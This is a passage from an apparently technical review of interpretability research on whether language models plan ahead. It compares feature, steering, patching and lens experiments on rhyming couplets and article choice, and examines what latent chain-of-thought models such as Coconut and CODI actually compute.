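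Boosting also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so they have at least part of the mechanism. When these models wrongly wrote "a", far fewer planning features were active than when they correctly wrote "an". Their failures seem to come at least partly from activating the noun too weakly before the article.

The experiments on "a" and "an" mainly test backward planning, because they measure the word before the noun. The same features also appear able to produce the noun, since the models often wrote it when the features were added to unrelated stories. But the models seldom put "a" or "an" before it, so activating the noun's features doesn't prepare the article in every context.

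The same approach worked much less well in Spanish, where the models had to choose "el" or "la" before a noun. Recall for "la" never exceeded 60%, and changing the planning features had little effect, apparently because few were active. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the models may not be proficient enough in Spanish. This result is a reason not to treat the English mechanism as a general planning ability, and Hanna and Ameisen expect models to learn planning separately for different tasks.

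### Is "an accountant" one unit?

A model might treat "an accountant" as a single item that takes two tokens. Choosing "an" would then be like writing the first fragment of a long word, and it would be odd to call that planning.

Hanna and Ameisen answer this objection with the dog examples, where the model has to calculate the number from the prompt and it is much less plausible that it stores "is 1" as a unit. In those examples, too, removing the planning features made the correct verb less likely, and boosting them made it more likely.

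Another of their results counts against the objection. When given the wrong article, the best models still wrote the intended noun in 30% to 40% of cases, so the noun was available separately from its usual article at least some of the time. The remaining cases don't show that the two formed a unit, because a model that follows grammar should write a different noun after the wrong article.

They also tried ten Chinese sentences in which a measure word, similar to "loaf" in "a loaf of bread", has to match the noun after it. Replacing the features for one noun with those for another produced the expected measure word in 20% to 52% of cases, and the rate was generally higher in larger models. Freezing later features roughly halved the effect. The sample is small, and the same objection could apply to a measure word and its noun, so the arithmetic task is still the stronger evidence against it.

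These experiments are good evidence of backward planning over the shortest possible distance. In each, only one word comes between the point where the researchers intervened and the planned word, so the results can't show whether the model could plan a whole line to fit its ending.

### Rhyme without much preparation

To test longer distances, Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen3-32B write 985 opening lines for couplets on 43 topics, then asked each model for the second line. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting pairs that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page".

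In the larger models, the circuits mostly showed a late search for the rhyme. One couplet began "Fury burns where calm once stayed", and the model continued "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". Partway through the second line, the model activated features that indicate a line of poetry is about to end. These features made attention heads attend to the end of the first line and bring forward features for the sound "-ayed", which then promoted "laid".

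Amplifying the circuit's near-end features early in the line made models rhyme more than two words too soon. On couplets that the models had previously rhymed every time, suppressing these features cut the rhyming rate to below 20% in all but the smallest model. The models still wrote fluently, so the intervention had not simply broken them.

The sound features at the end of the first line were the best candidates for a plan. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed them and amplified those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The 14-billion-parameter model switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which they count as forward planning. But "-ayed" is also the sound of a word the model has just read. Changing the features for that sound could change the information the model retrieves from the first line near the end of the second, even if it hadn't selected a rhyming word in advance. The result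 is better evidence that the model represents the required sound early than that it has already selected "laid".

Steering also changed the words before the rhyme, but these changes evidently did little to prepare for the new rhyme. In the two largest models tested, steered lines departed from the originals earlier than randomly sampled lines did. The researchers then removed the last word from each original and steered line and had the models complete it while still steering towards the new rhyme. The models reached that rhyme about equally often from both sets of lines. Without steering, they completed even the steered lines with the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases.

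The rule for finding sound features missed some of them, so the interventions may understate the features' influence. Labels such as "-ayed" also oversimplify the features. Qwen3 often represents the vowel and the final consonant separately. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues describe models that predict a rhyme for "bent" with features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es". They don't know whether the models combine these rough cues or the transcoder has split one representation into several.

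### Planning a phrase in prose

A few of the couplet circuits contained a feature for a specific word before the model wrote it. For example, a "say night" feature was active before "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen wondered whether such features prepare short phrases, even if they don't shape whole lines. They amplified the features in fragments of simple children's stories, where the models had little reason to be planning a particular word.

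One story began "One day, a girl named Mia went for a walk. She saw a cat". Without steering, the model continued "and started to follow it". Amplifying the "say night" feature changed the continuation to "in the night". Amplifying a feature for "dream" produced phrases such as "had a recurring dream". In both cases, the model added words that led naturally to the target word instead of inserting it alone.

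The researchers checked whether each output contained the target word, stayed coherent and had new wording that prepared for that word. Another language model judged coherence, but it missed some incoherent text, so the researchers also checked a sample by hand. Larger models met all three conditions more often, but even the 14-billion-parameter model did so in about 10% of cases. The results also depended on whether the researchers amplified the features to three, five or seven times their original activations. The 10% therefore measures how often amplifying features can make the model prepare for a word, and the rate in ordinary writing could be quite different.

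## Replacing and steering the hidden states thought to hold a plan

Feature experiments can miss a plan if the auxiliary network never learned a feature for it, or if researchers choose the wrong feature because its label is misleading. Changing a whole hidden state avoids both problems. Researchers only have to decide which layer and position to change, and they can repeat the test on many models without training anything. But a whole state also holds the topic, the style and the sound of the last word, so a successful intervention doesn't show which part of the state caused the effect.

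### Steering a rhyme in 23 models

In a 2026 ICLR paper, Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models from the Gemma2, Gemma3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose ten groups of rhyming words, such as words ending in "-ing" or "-ight", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 opening lines for each group. They used 85 lines from each group to build steering vectors and kept the other 20 for testing.

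To steer from "-ing" to "-ight", they average the hidden states at one position over the 85 lines of each group and take the difference:

$$s = 1.5\left(\bar{h}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{h}_{\text{-ing}}\right)$$

During generation, Maar and colleagues add $s$ to the hidden state at a single token, in one layer, and don't add it at any later token. The chosen token is either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. A multiplier of 1 would move the average "-ing" state exactly onto the average "-ight" state, but they found that slightly larger values worked more consistently.

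In one example, Gemma2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When it was steered towards rhyming with "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Steering at the last word worked in every model, usually in the lower layers. In most models, it produced the new rhyme about as often as the model produced the correct rhyme without steering. The clear exceptions were the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhyme poorly even without steering. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in some middle layers of Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, and in those models it was slightly less effective than steering at the last word. The reported rates are for the layer and position that worked best for each model and pair of rhymes, so they are probably a little optimistic.

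Jacopin objects that a fixed multiplier disturbs different models by different amounts. In a partial replication, the steering vectors had a length of about 4 in Llama 3.2 1B and 116 in Gemma 2 2B. However, the multiplier is relative to the distance between two kinds of prompt in the same model, so a longer vector doesn't necessarily disturb the model more. The objection is a good reason not to rank models by how well steering works, but it doesn't undermine the finding that steering works in each of them.

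### Regrowing the last word

Steering could change only the last word of a line. To test for this, Maar and colleagues remove the first line of a finished couplet and the last word of the second, and let the model supply a new last word. For example, Gemma2 9B followed a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". In the test, a model would receive only "And stood for years, enduring every". The prompt no longer contains "brick", so if the model still tends to write "trick", the words before it must make that ending likely.

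In every model, the regenerated word belonged to the original rhyme group more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often the other groups appeared. After lines written under steering, the regenerated word fit the new rhyme about as often as it fit the original rhyme after ordinary lines. Steering had therefore changed the middle of the line to suit its new ending.

Hanna and Ameisen found almost no such preparation in Qwen3, but they left the first line in place. A model that can still attend to the rhyme word in that line can find a rhyme whatever words come in between, which would hide any modest help from those words. With the first line removed, the model has only those words to guide it. The two results are compatible if the middle of a line slightly favours its rhyme, but too weakly to matter when the rhyme word is still visible. The studies also used different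 models and steering methods, so removing the first line may not explain the whole difference.

A model that improvises could also pass the regrowing test, by attending back to "-ight" as it writes and giving higher probability to words that often come before such endings.

Maar and colleagues also measured how soon steering affects the line by running a model on the same second line of a couplet with and without steering, then comparing its predictions at each token. In one example from Gemma3 27B, steering changed the top prediction after the first word, "Now", from "it" to "all". Steering tended to change predictions at more points in the line in larger models, but model size made less difference to how early the changes began. An early effect didn't guarantee a better couplet, since models sometimes reached a suitable rhyme before the line's natural end.

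### Two heads in Gemma2 9B

To see how the steering effect reaches later words, Maar and colleagues steered Gemma2 9B at the line break in layer 27 and examined four couplets at points where steering changed the next word. Two attention heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, accounted for most of the effect. They ran the model without steering but replaced these two heads' outputs with those from the steered run, then compared the logits of the first tokens of the steered and unsteered continuations.

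For the couplet about the brick house, the steered continuation was "sun and rain" and the unsteered one "every trick". The difference in logits was −2.6 without steering, 5.48 with steering and 4.61 with only the two heads changed. The heads therefore recovered

$$\frac{4.61 - (-2.6)}{5.48 - (-2.6)} = \frac{7.21}{8.08} \approx 89\%$$

of the effect. Across the four couplets the figure ranged from 59% to 93%. In one of them the heads recovered 66%, but the difference only rose to −1.07, so the model still preferred its original continuation. Feedforward networks in layers 30 to 39 turned the information from these heads into predictions of particular words.

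Both heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break throughout the second line, but they make a significant difference only at certain points, usually near the end. This looks more like repeatedly retrieving information from the first line than like making one decision and carrying it forward. The experiment also traces an added vector, and rhyme information may take a different path in an ordinary run.

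### Steering the answer to a question

The same method can test the choice between "a" and "an". Maar and colleagues paired nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and wrote questions that suggest each noun. They built the steering vectors from 13 questions per noun and tested them on five more, along with seven neutral questions per pair, such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

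Adding the vector near the end of the question made the target noun more common. In all 23 models, it also shifted the article toward the one that fits the target noun. When the question strongly suggested the other noun, the target noun appeared much less often than it does in answers to questions that call for it. The researchers suggest that in such cases the answer is spread over several positions and layers, so changing one state can't replace it.

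The change of article is weaker evidence of backward planning than it seems. The two nouns in every pair take different articles, so the steering vector also contains whatever distinguishes questions answered with "an" from questions answered with "a". The vector could therefore make one article more likely directly, and that article would then limit which nouns can follow.

A smaller experiment on Gemma3 27B partly addresses this. One question was "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", and the answer began "Now there". The model normally continues "are 3". Steering towards the answer "1" at the question mark produced "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When the researchers wrote "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never answered "1". The steering vector must therefore have changed the number in some way other than by changing the verb.

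This worked on few questions. Steering produced "is" in only 9.4% of cases across the test questions with the answer 3. If the question about keys was one of the ten test questions, it accounts for nearly all of that 9.4%. Steering in the opposite direction produced "are" in 52.8% of cases but never produced the number 3. Since the vector changed the verb but not the number, it probably acts on the grammar rather than on a planned answer.

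### Encoded at the line break, but rarely used

Activation patching inserts a state that the model produced, so researchers don't have to choose a steering strength. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui combined patching with probes to compare what a state encodes with what the model uses. They tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

Their baseline is the probes on ordinary text that predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than word frequency did. That test covered about 21,000 tokens, so a small sample can't explain the failure.

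For the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 couplets, and each model wrote its own second lines. Linear probes learned to predict the second line's last word, which came on average eight tokens after the line break. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break predicted that word far better than the ordinary-text probes predicted words at that distance. They also did better than probes at the first few words of the second line, even though those words are closer to the rhyme.

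The advantage of the line break over the next position grew with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was indistinguishable from zero in models with up to 8 billion parameters and clearly positive in the largest ones.

This shows that the state encodes something about the rhyme, but a probe could succeed without finding a planned word. If attention has carried information about "fright" to the line break, the probe can predict "night" because couplets with "fright" often end that way. In ordinary text, no earlier word limits the eighth token ahead in this way. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the line break may just accumulate such information and that later computation in the model may not use it.

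They test whether the model uses the hidden state thought to hold a plan, using five pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line. In one pair, the first line is "She felt a sudden sense of fright" in one prompt and ends in "fear" instead in the other. They save a hidden state from the "fear" prompt, substitute it for the one at the same position in the "fright" prompt, and sample the second line 20 times. The substitution succeeds if the second line rhymes with "fear", as "and hoped that someone would appear" does.

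Replacing the states in every layer at one position gave these rates:

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

No other model exceeded 7% at the line break. Size alone evidently doesn't explain the exception, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama model behaves like much smaller ones. This experiment did not include Gemma2 9B, in which steering at the line break also worked.

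Patching Gemma-3-27B's 62 layers one at a time showed which position affects the rhyme at each depth. In the early layers, patching the last word redirects the rhyme and patching the line break does nothing. Near layer 30, the effect moves from the last word to the line break, where it peaks at 63% in layer 33. Attention apparently copies the rhyme information to the line break at about that depth. Patching the line break earlier has no effect because the later copy restores the original rhyme, and patching the last word afterwards is too late because the information has already been copied.

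The 63% peak has a 95% interval of 48% to 78%, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. The 100 sampled lines came from only five pairs of prompts, which limits how far the exact figure generalises. A check with steering vectors for ten rhyme groups supports the overall pattern. Steering at the line break succeeded in 85% to 95% of cases between layers 30 and 40 of Gemma-3-27B but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

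Jacopin ran a similar patching test on Gemma 2 2B, where earlier attempts to steer the rhyme through features at the line break had failed. Unlike those attempts, patching doesn't depend on finding the right features. Replacing the line break's state in every layer produced the other prompt's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the test was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%. The states from the two prompts did differ, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.925, so the line break encoded something about the preceding word, but this had no detectable effect on the rhyme.

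### Five heads that copy the rhyme

To find the attention heads that caused the change in Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui then ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly each attends from the line break to the last word. The top three, one in layer 30 and two in layer 28, gave that word at least 95% of their attention.

Replacing the output of any single attention head, or of the top three together, had no effect. Replacing the top five produced the new rhyme in 46% of lines, about three-quarters of the rate from replacing the whole state. The effect appears only when enough heads change together, so each head's contribution is hard to determine.

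A stricter test isolated the route from the last word through these heads to the line break. The researchers first ran the original prompt with only the last word's state replaced and saved the heads' outputs at the line break. They then ran the same prompt without replacing that state and inserted only the saved outputs. This produced the new rhyme in 57% of lines, or 90% of the rate from replacing the whole state. Similar patches to randomly chosen heads, heads that attend mainly to the comma, and feedforward networks had no effect.

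The 90% rate is uncertain because it again depends on five pairs of prompts. It also fell to 32% when the researchers patched 15 heads instead of five.

### From "coming fight" to "morning light"

Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to change a planned word in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they gave Claude the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and Claude completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight."

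They exchanged "fight" for "light" using the lens's directions for the two words. If $V$ is the matrix with these two directions as its columns and $V^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse, the swap is

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\left(\sigma(c) - c\right)$$

Here the two numbers in $c$ give the amount of each direction in the state, and $\sigma$ swaps them. A state with 3 units of "fight" and 1 of "light" ends up with 1 of "fight" and 3 of "light". The rest of the state stays the same.

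After the swap, Claude's next word changed from "coming" to "morning", and the line ended in "morning light". "Morning" fits the new rhyme word, "light", as backward planning requires.

The researchers applied the swap at every position, including the one that predicts "coming" or "morning", so the result doesn't show that the line break alone stored the plan. If the swap continued as Claude wrote, it could also have directly made "light" more likely once "morning" was in place. The earlier change to "morning" is therefore more informative, but a state that represents light might favour "morning" simply as a related word. Swapping in a related word that doesn't rhyme, such as "sun", would test this. If Claude still wrote "morning", its choice would not depend on a planned rhyme.

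This example is also a single couplet, and the researchers report no success rate for it. In the same model, similar swaps on 50 factual questions with an unstated intermediate step gave the expected new answer in 70% of cases, but that rate may not apply to poetry.

### A cue or a plan?

Changing the state at "fright", like changing the sound features in Qwen3, may not show planning. If the model attends to that state when it needs a rhyme, the intervention works much like editing the prompt, even if the model has not planned the rhyme in advance.

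The layers at which these interventions work support this explanation. Steering at the last word usually works in the lower layers, where the state still mostly represents the word itself, so replacing the state is nearly the same as replacing the word. In one example from Ma and Rui, a patch at layer 0 replaced "dark" with "night", and the model wrote "and then she saw a strange and eerie light".

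There is also direct evidence that a model can retrieve the sound late. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025) identified an attention head in Llama 3.2 that attends from the final token of a rhyming prompt to the word that the model must rhyme with. The head appears to move information about that word's sound to the final token, where the model can use it immediately. Two other heads had nearly identical attention patterns, and leaving any one of the three intact preserved the model's original rhyming ability.

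Researchers disagree about whether using such a cue counts as planning. Maar and colleagues say it does if the early state encodes a property of the later word, such as the sound "-ight", and changing it predictably affects that word. Hanna and Ameisen likewise count redirecting the rhyme through sound features as forward planning, although they found little backward planning in couplets. Ma and Rui instead describe models that depend on the last word as conditioning on it, and reserve the idea of a newly formed planning site for the line break. Their written definition is broader, since it covers any state whose replacement redirects the rhyme, which would include the state at the last word.

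The stricter use is more helpful because a sound such as "-ight" fits "light", "night", "fight" and many other words. A model that has stored only the sound has a constraint on its ending, but may not have selected an ending.

Finding the rhyme sound at the line break doesn't show that the model has already chosen a word to end the second line. The five heads in Gemma-3-27B copy information about the first line's last word, so the line break may hold only that information. Storing it there before writing the second line is still a form of preparation, but the patching experiment can't show whether the state represents "something rhyming with fear" or the specific word "appear".

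A better test changes the planned word without changing the required sound. The swap from "fight" to "light" does this, because both words rhyme with "night". The earlier experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which suppressing "rabbit" led to "habit", does too. A changed rhyme cue can't explain either result, although related meanings might still explain the swap from "fight" to "light".

Maar and colleagues tried the same kind of test on open models. They built vectors from first lines that strongly suggested either "night" or "light" as the ending, then steered at the line break after a line ending in "tight". This changed the probability of the intended word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B, less than when they steered between rhyme groups. The larger model may therefore represent particular endings to some extent. But lines written to suggest "night" probably differ in subject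 from those written to suggest "light", so the vector could have favoured one ending by changing the topic of the second line, without the model planning either word. Also, only a handful of prompts passed the researchers' filter.

The couplet studies are easier to reconcile when their positions and definitions stand side by side:

| Study | Models | Where researchers intervened | Result | What the study requires for planning |
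|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Word features at the line break | Changed the ending and the words before it | An ending chosen before the line begins, which shapes the line |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, one couplet | Features that promote the rhyme | Affected the output only at the final word | An early feature for the word that also affects earlier words |
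| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, up to 14B | Sound features at the end of the first line | Changed the rhyme, but with little preparation for it | A representation that causes both the word and a suitable context |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Whole state at the last word or line break | Last word worked in all, line break mainly in two Gemma models | An early state that encodes a property of the word and makes earlier words favour it |
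| Ma and Rui | Three families, 0.6B to 70B | Whole state at the last word or line break | Line break worked only in Gemma-3-27B | A state whose replacement redirects the rhyme |
| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Features at every position, and the whole state at the line break in one model | Line break did not redirect the rhyme | A representation of the word at the line break |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, one couplet | Directions for two words, at every position | "Coming fight" became "morning light" | A stored future output that affects the next word |

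The studies appear to conflict mostly because they differ on whether an effect at the last word counts as planning. Those that count it find planning in small models, while those that look for an effect at the line break find it in few models of any size. The experiments agree reasonably well on what happens at each position. The evidence that a model has chosen a particular word remains strongest in Claude, where outsiders can't repeat the experiments.

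### What an inserted state can show

An intervention shows what a model can do with a state, but the model may not use that state the same way without the intervention. Ma and Rui raise this concern about their main result and say that further experiments on the five heads would help show whether Gemma-3-27B normally reads the rhyme from the line break or responds to it there only after patching.

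In the patched prompt, the state at the line break points to a rhyme with "fear", but the first line still ends in "fright". If the output rhymes with "fear", the state at the line break influenced the rhyme more than the word "fright" did. In an ordinary run, both positions point to the same rhyme, and the model could use either one.

This also makes a failed patch harder to interpret. Qwen3-32B may not use the state at the line break, or it may use the states at both positions and give more weight to the one at the word itself. Maar and colleagues suggest that information flowing directly from the last word weakens steering at the line break in the Gemma models. A failed patch shows that changing the state at the line break isn't enough to redirect the rhyme, but that state may still contribute to it.

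Blocking attention gives better evidence about what the model ordinarily uses, because it removes a route for information without inserting a new rhyme. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to both the last word and the line break in Gemma3 27B, the model could no longer do the task well. It still rhymed and led up to the rhyme well when they blocked only one, though it did best on the regrowing test with both available. The model's own state at the line break therefore seems to carry usable information, but the model doesn't depend on it while the last word is available.

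Running the same experiment on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B would help explain why patching failed in those models. Researchers could let the line break attend to the rhyme word but block every position in the second line from attending to it. If the models still rhymed, they must be getting the sound from the line break or another intermediate position. If they stopped rhyming, they probably make little use of the information that probes find at the line break.

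Researchers can also observe features without intervening on the model. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found a feature that responds to words rhyming with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets with that rhyme, it was also regularly active on the line break after the first line, but not on the one after the second, when no further rhyme was due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responded to the rhyming words but not specifically to the line break. These findings match the steering results for both models. They are only correlational, but they come from unaltered hidden states, so they make it less likely that steering created the representation at Gemma's line break.

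Steering with a multiplier of 1.5 pushes a hidden state beyond the average for the target rhyme, perhaps further than the model would normally go. Patching inserts a state from a real run, though that state may not fit the surrounding text. The two methods agree on Gemma-3-27B, which is stronger evidence than either result alone because excessive steering strength can't explain why patching works.

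A model may use a representation for one task and not for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in languages such as Spanish and swapped the lens's directions for "Spanish" and "French" across the tokens of the question. The swap changed Claude's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but Claude still wrote fluent Spanish when they asked it to continue the passage. "Spanish" appeared in the lens's readouts at similar rates in both tasks over eight passages. So a swap that changes the end of a couplet is good evidence about that couplet, but the same word in a readout from ordinary prose may have no effect on what the model writes next.

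## Projected words taken as steps of reasoning

When a readout has "spider" in one layer and "eight" in a later one, the two words can look like steps of reasoning. They sometimes are, and researchers have tested this in a few cases.

### Readings that passed a test

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly completed with 49. A person would add 4 and 17 to get 21, double that to get 42, then add 7 to get 49. The Jacobian lens returned the same three numbers at the end of the prompt. They climbed the ranking together until about layer 71 (on the paper's depth scale of 0 to 100), where 21 reached first place. The number 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 only in the last few layers.

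The order alone is weaker evidence than it seems. Since 49 is the model's output, any lens will show it at the end. The other two numbers would appear in the right order half the time by chance, and an arithmetic prompt may raise many numbers in the ranking. The researchers therefore used activation patching, and found that each value affected the answer at about the depth where the lens showed it. According to *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, the same layers stood out when the researchers used directions found by averaging hidden states, without the lens, so the lens is unlikely to have produced the pattern by itself.

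Questions with one unstated step allow a more direct test. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They chose each replacement at random from concepts of the same kind. Across 50 questions, such swaps succeeded 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

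In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the concept took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer, so the model apparently used the concept before it had the answer. If exchanging "spider" for "ant" had worked only because the "spider" direction overlapped with the one for "8", and so brought in some "6" directly, both swaps should have started to work at the same depth.

A further experiment used 90 questions. For each unstated concept, the researchers averaged hidden states from prompts that implied the concept in different words, then split the resulting vector into a part made of 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the researchers also held the concept's lens directions at their original values.

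A word's strength in the readout also matters. In another test, the researchers applied the same swap, such as France for China, to several questions about a country, month, animal or number. The swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only faintly present before the swap. Number words were the faintest and gave poor results, so a number that ranks low in a readout is weak evidence of a calculation.

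### Words that are visible but unused

A prominent word in a readout can be misleading. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Spanish passages, "Spanish" appeared in the readouts even when swapping in "French" had no effect. The swap changed the currency Claude named from the peseta to the franc. But when the researchers inserted a French sentence into the passage and asked whether the language changed partway through, Claude answered yes with or without the swap. Someone who saw "Spanish" during that task could easily conclude that the model was comparing each sentence with that label, and would probably be wrong.

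In another experiment, the absence of words from the readouts was more misleading than their presence. The model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires some record of each line's length. It broke its lines at about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the readouts. When the researchers asked for the length of a line instead, numbers appeared at twenty positions and the model answered 46. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks.

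| Task | Relevant word in the readout | Swapping it changes the result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Yes | Yes |
| Name the currency of a country that speaks it | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Yes | No |
| Notice a sentence in another language | Yes | No |
| State a line's length | Yes | Yes |
| Break a line at the right width | No | No |

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model uses these words when it has to report something or combine it flexibly with other information, but doesn't use them in routine processing. They say they can't predict which kind of processing a new task will use. Both tests were small, and the one on line lengths covered only eleven passages.

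A word may also appear because the prompt mentions it. In most trials where Claude copied an unrelated sentence, naming a concept in the prompt was enough to put it at the top of at least one readout. Telling the model to concentrate on the concept raised the rate only modestly, and telling it to ignore the concept lowered the rate, but not to zero. One therefore can't tell from the readout whether the model is working with a concept or has only recently read it.

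Other words are associations. After the model read the single word "shark", its readout included "whale", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". These are reasonable things to represent after "shark", but none of them is a step of reasoning. In a longer story, "submarine" could look like a plan for the plot.

### Models that reason in vectors

Most language models write out their longer reasoning, so a researcher can compare a readout with the text. Some experimental models replace the written steps with vectors, and a projection is often the only readable trace of these latent steps. In two common designs, Coconut and CODI, the model takes the last-layer hidden state at one position and uses it as the input at the next position, in place of a token's embedding. CODI first passes the vector through a small network. After a fixed number of latent steps, usually six, the model writes its answer.

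On short problems, projections of these vectors can be accurate. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* tested CODI on tasks in which one operation produces an intermediate value and a second uses it. The logit lens decoded the intermediate value at the latent positions. Corrupting part of the input lowered accuracy, and copying in the latent states from an intact run restored much of it, so those states carried information that the answer depended on.

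The pattern is less clear on longer problems. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) summarises findings that CODI takes shortcuts on longer chains, and that the last inputs can reach the answer through direct copying, bypassing the latent computation. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) intervened on individual steps in Coconut and CODI. A few steps had most of the influence, and effects often skipped intermediate steps. Reading six projections as six successive thoughts would therefore misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

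Reading projected words as steps of reasoning can mislead, as a claim about Coconut shows. The model's developers tested it on ProsQA, a set of puzzles with invented categories. For example, given that every dax is a wug and a zug, every wug is a blicket, and Rex is a dax, the model might have to decide whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. When the developers projected the latent steps onto the vocabulary, several categories received probability at once. They suggested that the model was exploring several paths in parallel.

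In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) trained a Coconut version of the smallest GPT-2 and then removed the latent steps. Accuracy fell only from 99.0% to 96.6%. They also tracked the projected probability of the categories across the latent steps and found that the final answer dominated from the first step. In a model that wrote out its reasoning, the correct next category had the highest probability at first, and the final answer overtook it at the end. They conclude that Coconut finds the answer while reading the question and copies it through the latent steps.

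Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, reached a similar result by stopping the latent reasoning early. They tested Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B. On ProsQA and another logic dataset, the models rarely needed any latent steps to settle on their final answer, while models that reasoned in text needed 47% to 98% of their written steps. They also trained models that could answer directly, after written reasoning, or after latent steps, so that all three modes shared the same training. Coconut's latent steps then gave no advantage over answering directly, and CODI's made a difference of at most 0.4 percentage points. CODI's earlier advantage probably came from training on written solutions.

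These experiments show that the steps are unnecessary, which is a narrower claim than that the model does nothing with them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that a model might still search when it has the steps available, or while it reads the prompt. The answer also depends on the model. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained models from scratch on a simplified version of ProsQA, the small ones depended heavily on their latent steps:

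| Number of layers | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with latent steps | 94.5% | 96.2% | 80.7% | 61.6% |
| Accuracy without them | 13.8% | 16.0% | 62.8% | 63.0% |

In the two-layer model, the projections did show signs that the model represented several possible next steps at once. The parallel-search interpretation may therefore be right for this much smaller model, even though it fails for the fine-tuned GPT-2, which was trained on nearly the same puzzle.

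### Finding a solution in the projections

School maths problems gave better evidence of latent reasoning, because both designs needed at least some of their latent steps to solve them. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes for a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe projected the latent vectors of a GPT-2 Coconut model onto the vocabulary, 30, 40 and 70 each ranked first at one position, in that order. Other entries in the projections included "whereas", "plus" and −20.

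A person who knows the solution will pick out the three useful numbers and ignore "whereas". To avoid relying on this kind of judgement, the researchers wrote a program that searches the top ten tokens for a complete solution, working backwards from the answer. For Coconut on GPT-2, the program found the reference solution in 54% of correctly answered problems. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and also letting the program take numbers from the question raised it to 93%. The other three models mostly encoded the results of steps, without the numbers that went into them. For these models, the rate was 65% to 71% when the program could use the question's numbers and 8% to 17% when it couldn't.

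The researchers also searched for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. Even the best of five such solutions turned up in only 2% to 8% of cases, so the top ten tokens are not so varied that the program can find any solution in them. This test is a little easy to pass, because a solution to another problem usually contains different numbers. A wrong solution built from the same problem's numbers would be harder to rule out.

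The program also found a valid solution in 24% to 36% of the problems that the models got wrong. In those cases, an incorrect solution was encoded more strongly. Someone who stopped at the first sensible sequence would credit the model with correct reasoning that didn't determine its answer.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for solutions without knowing them in advance, testing each candidate step by changing the prompt. If a vector encodes 10 × 3, changing the 10 to 11 should change its top number from 30 to 33. They tried three such changes per step on 460 problems whose numbers were all different and each fitted in one token. For Coconut on GPT-2, a full solution passed in 93% of correctly answered problems if each step needed only one successful change, and in 67% if all three had to succeed. A full solution passed far less often when the model's answer was wrong.

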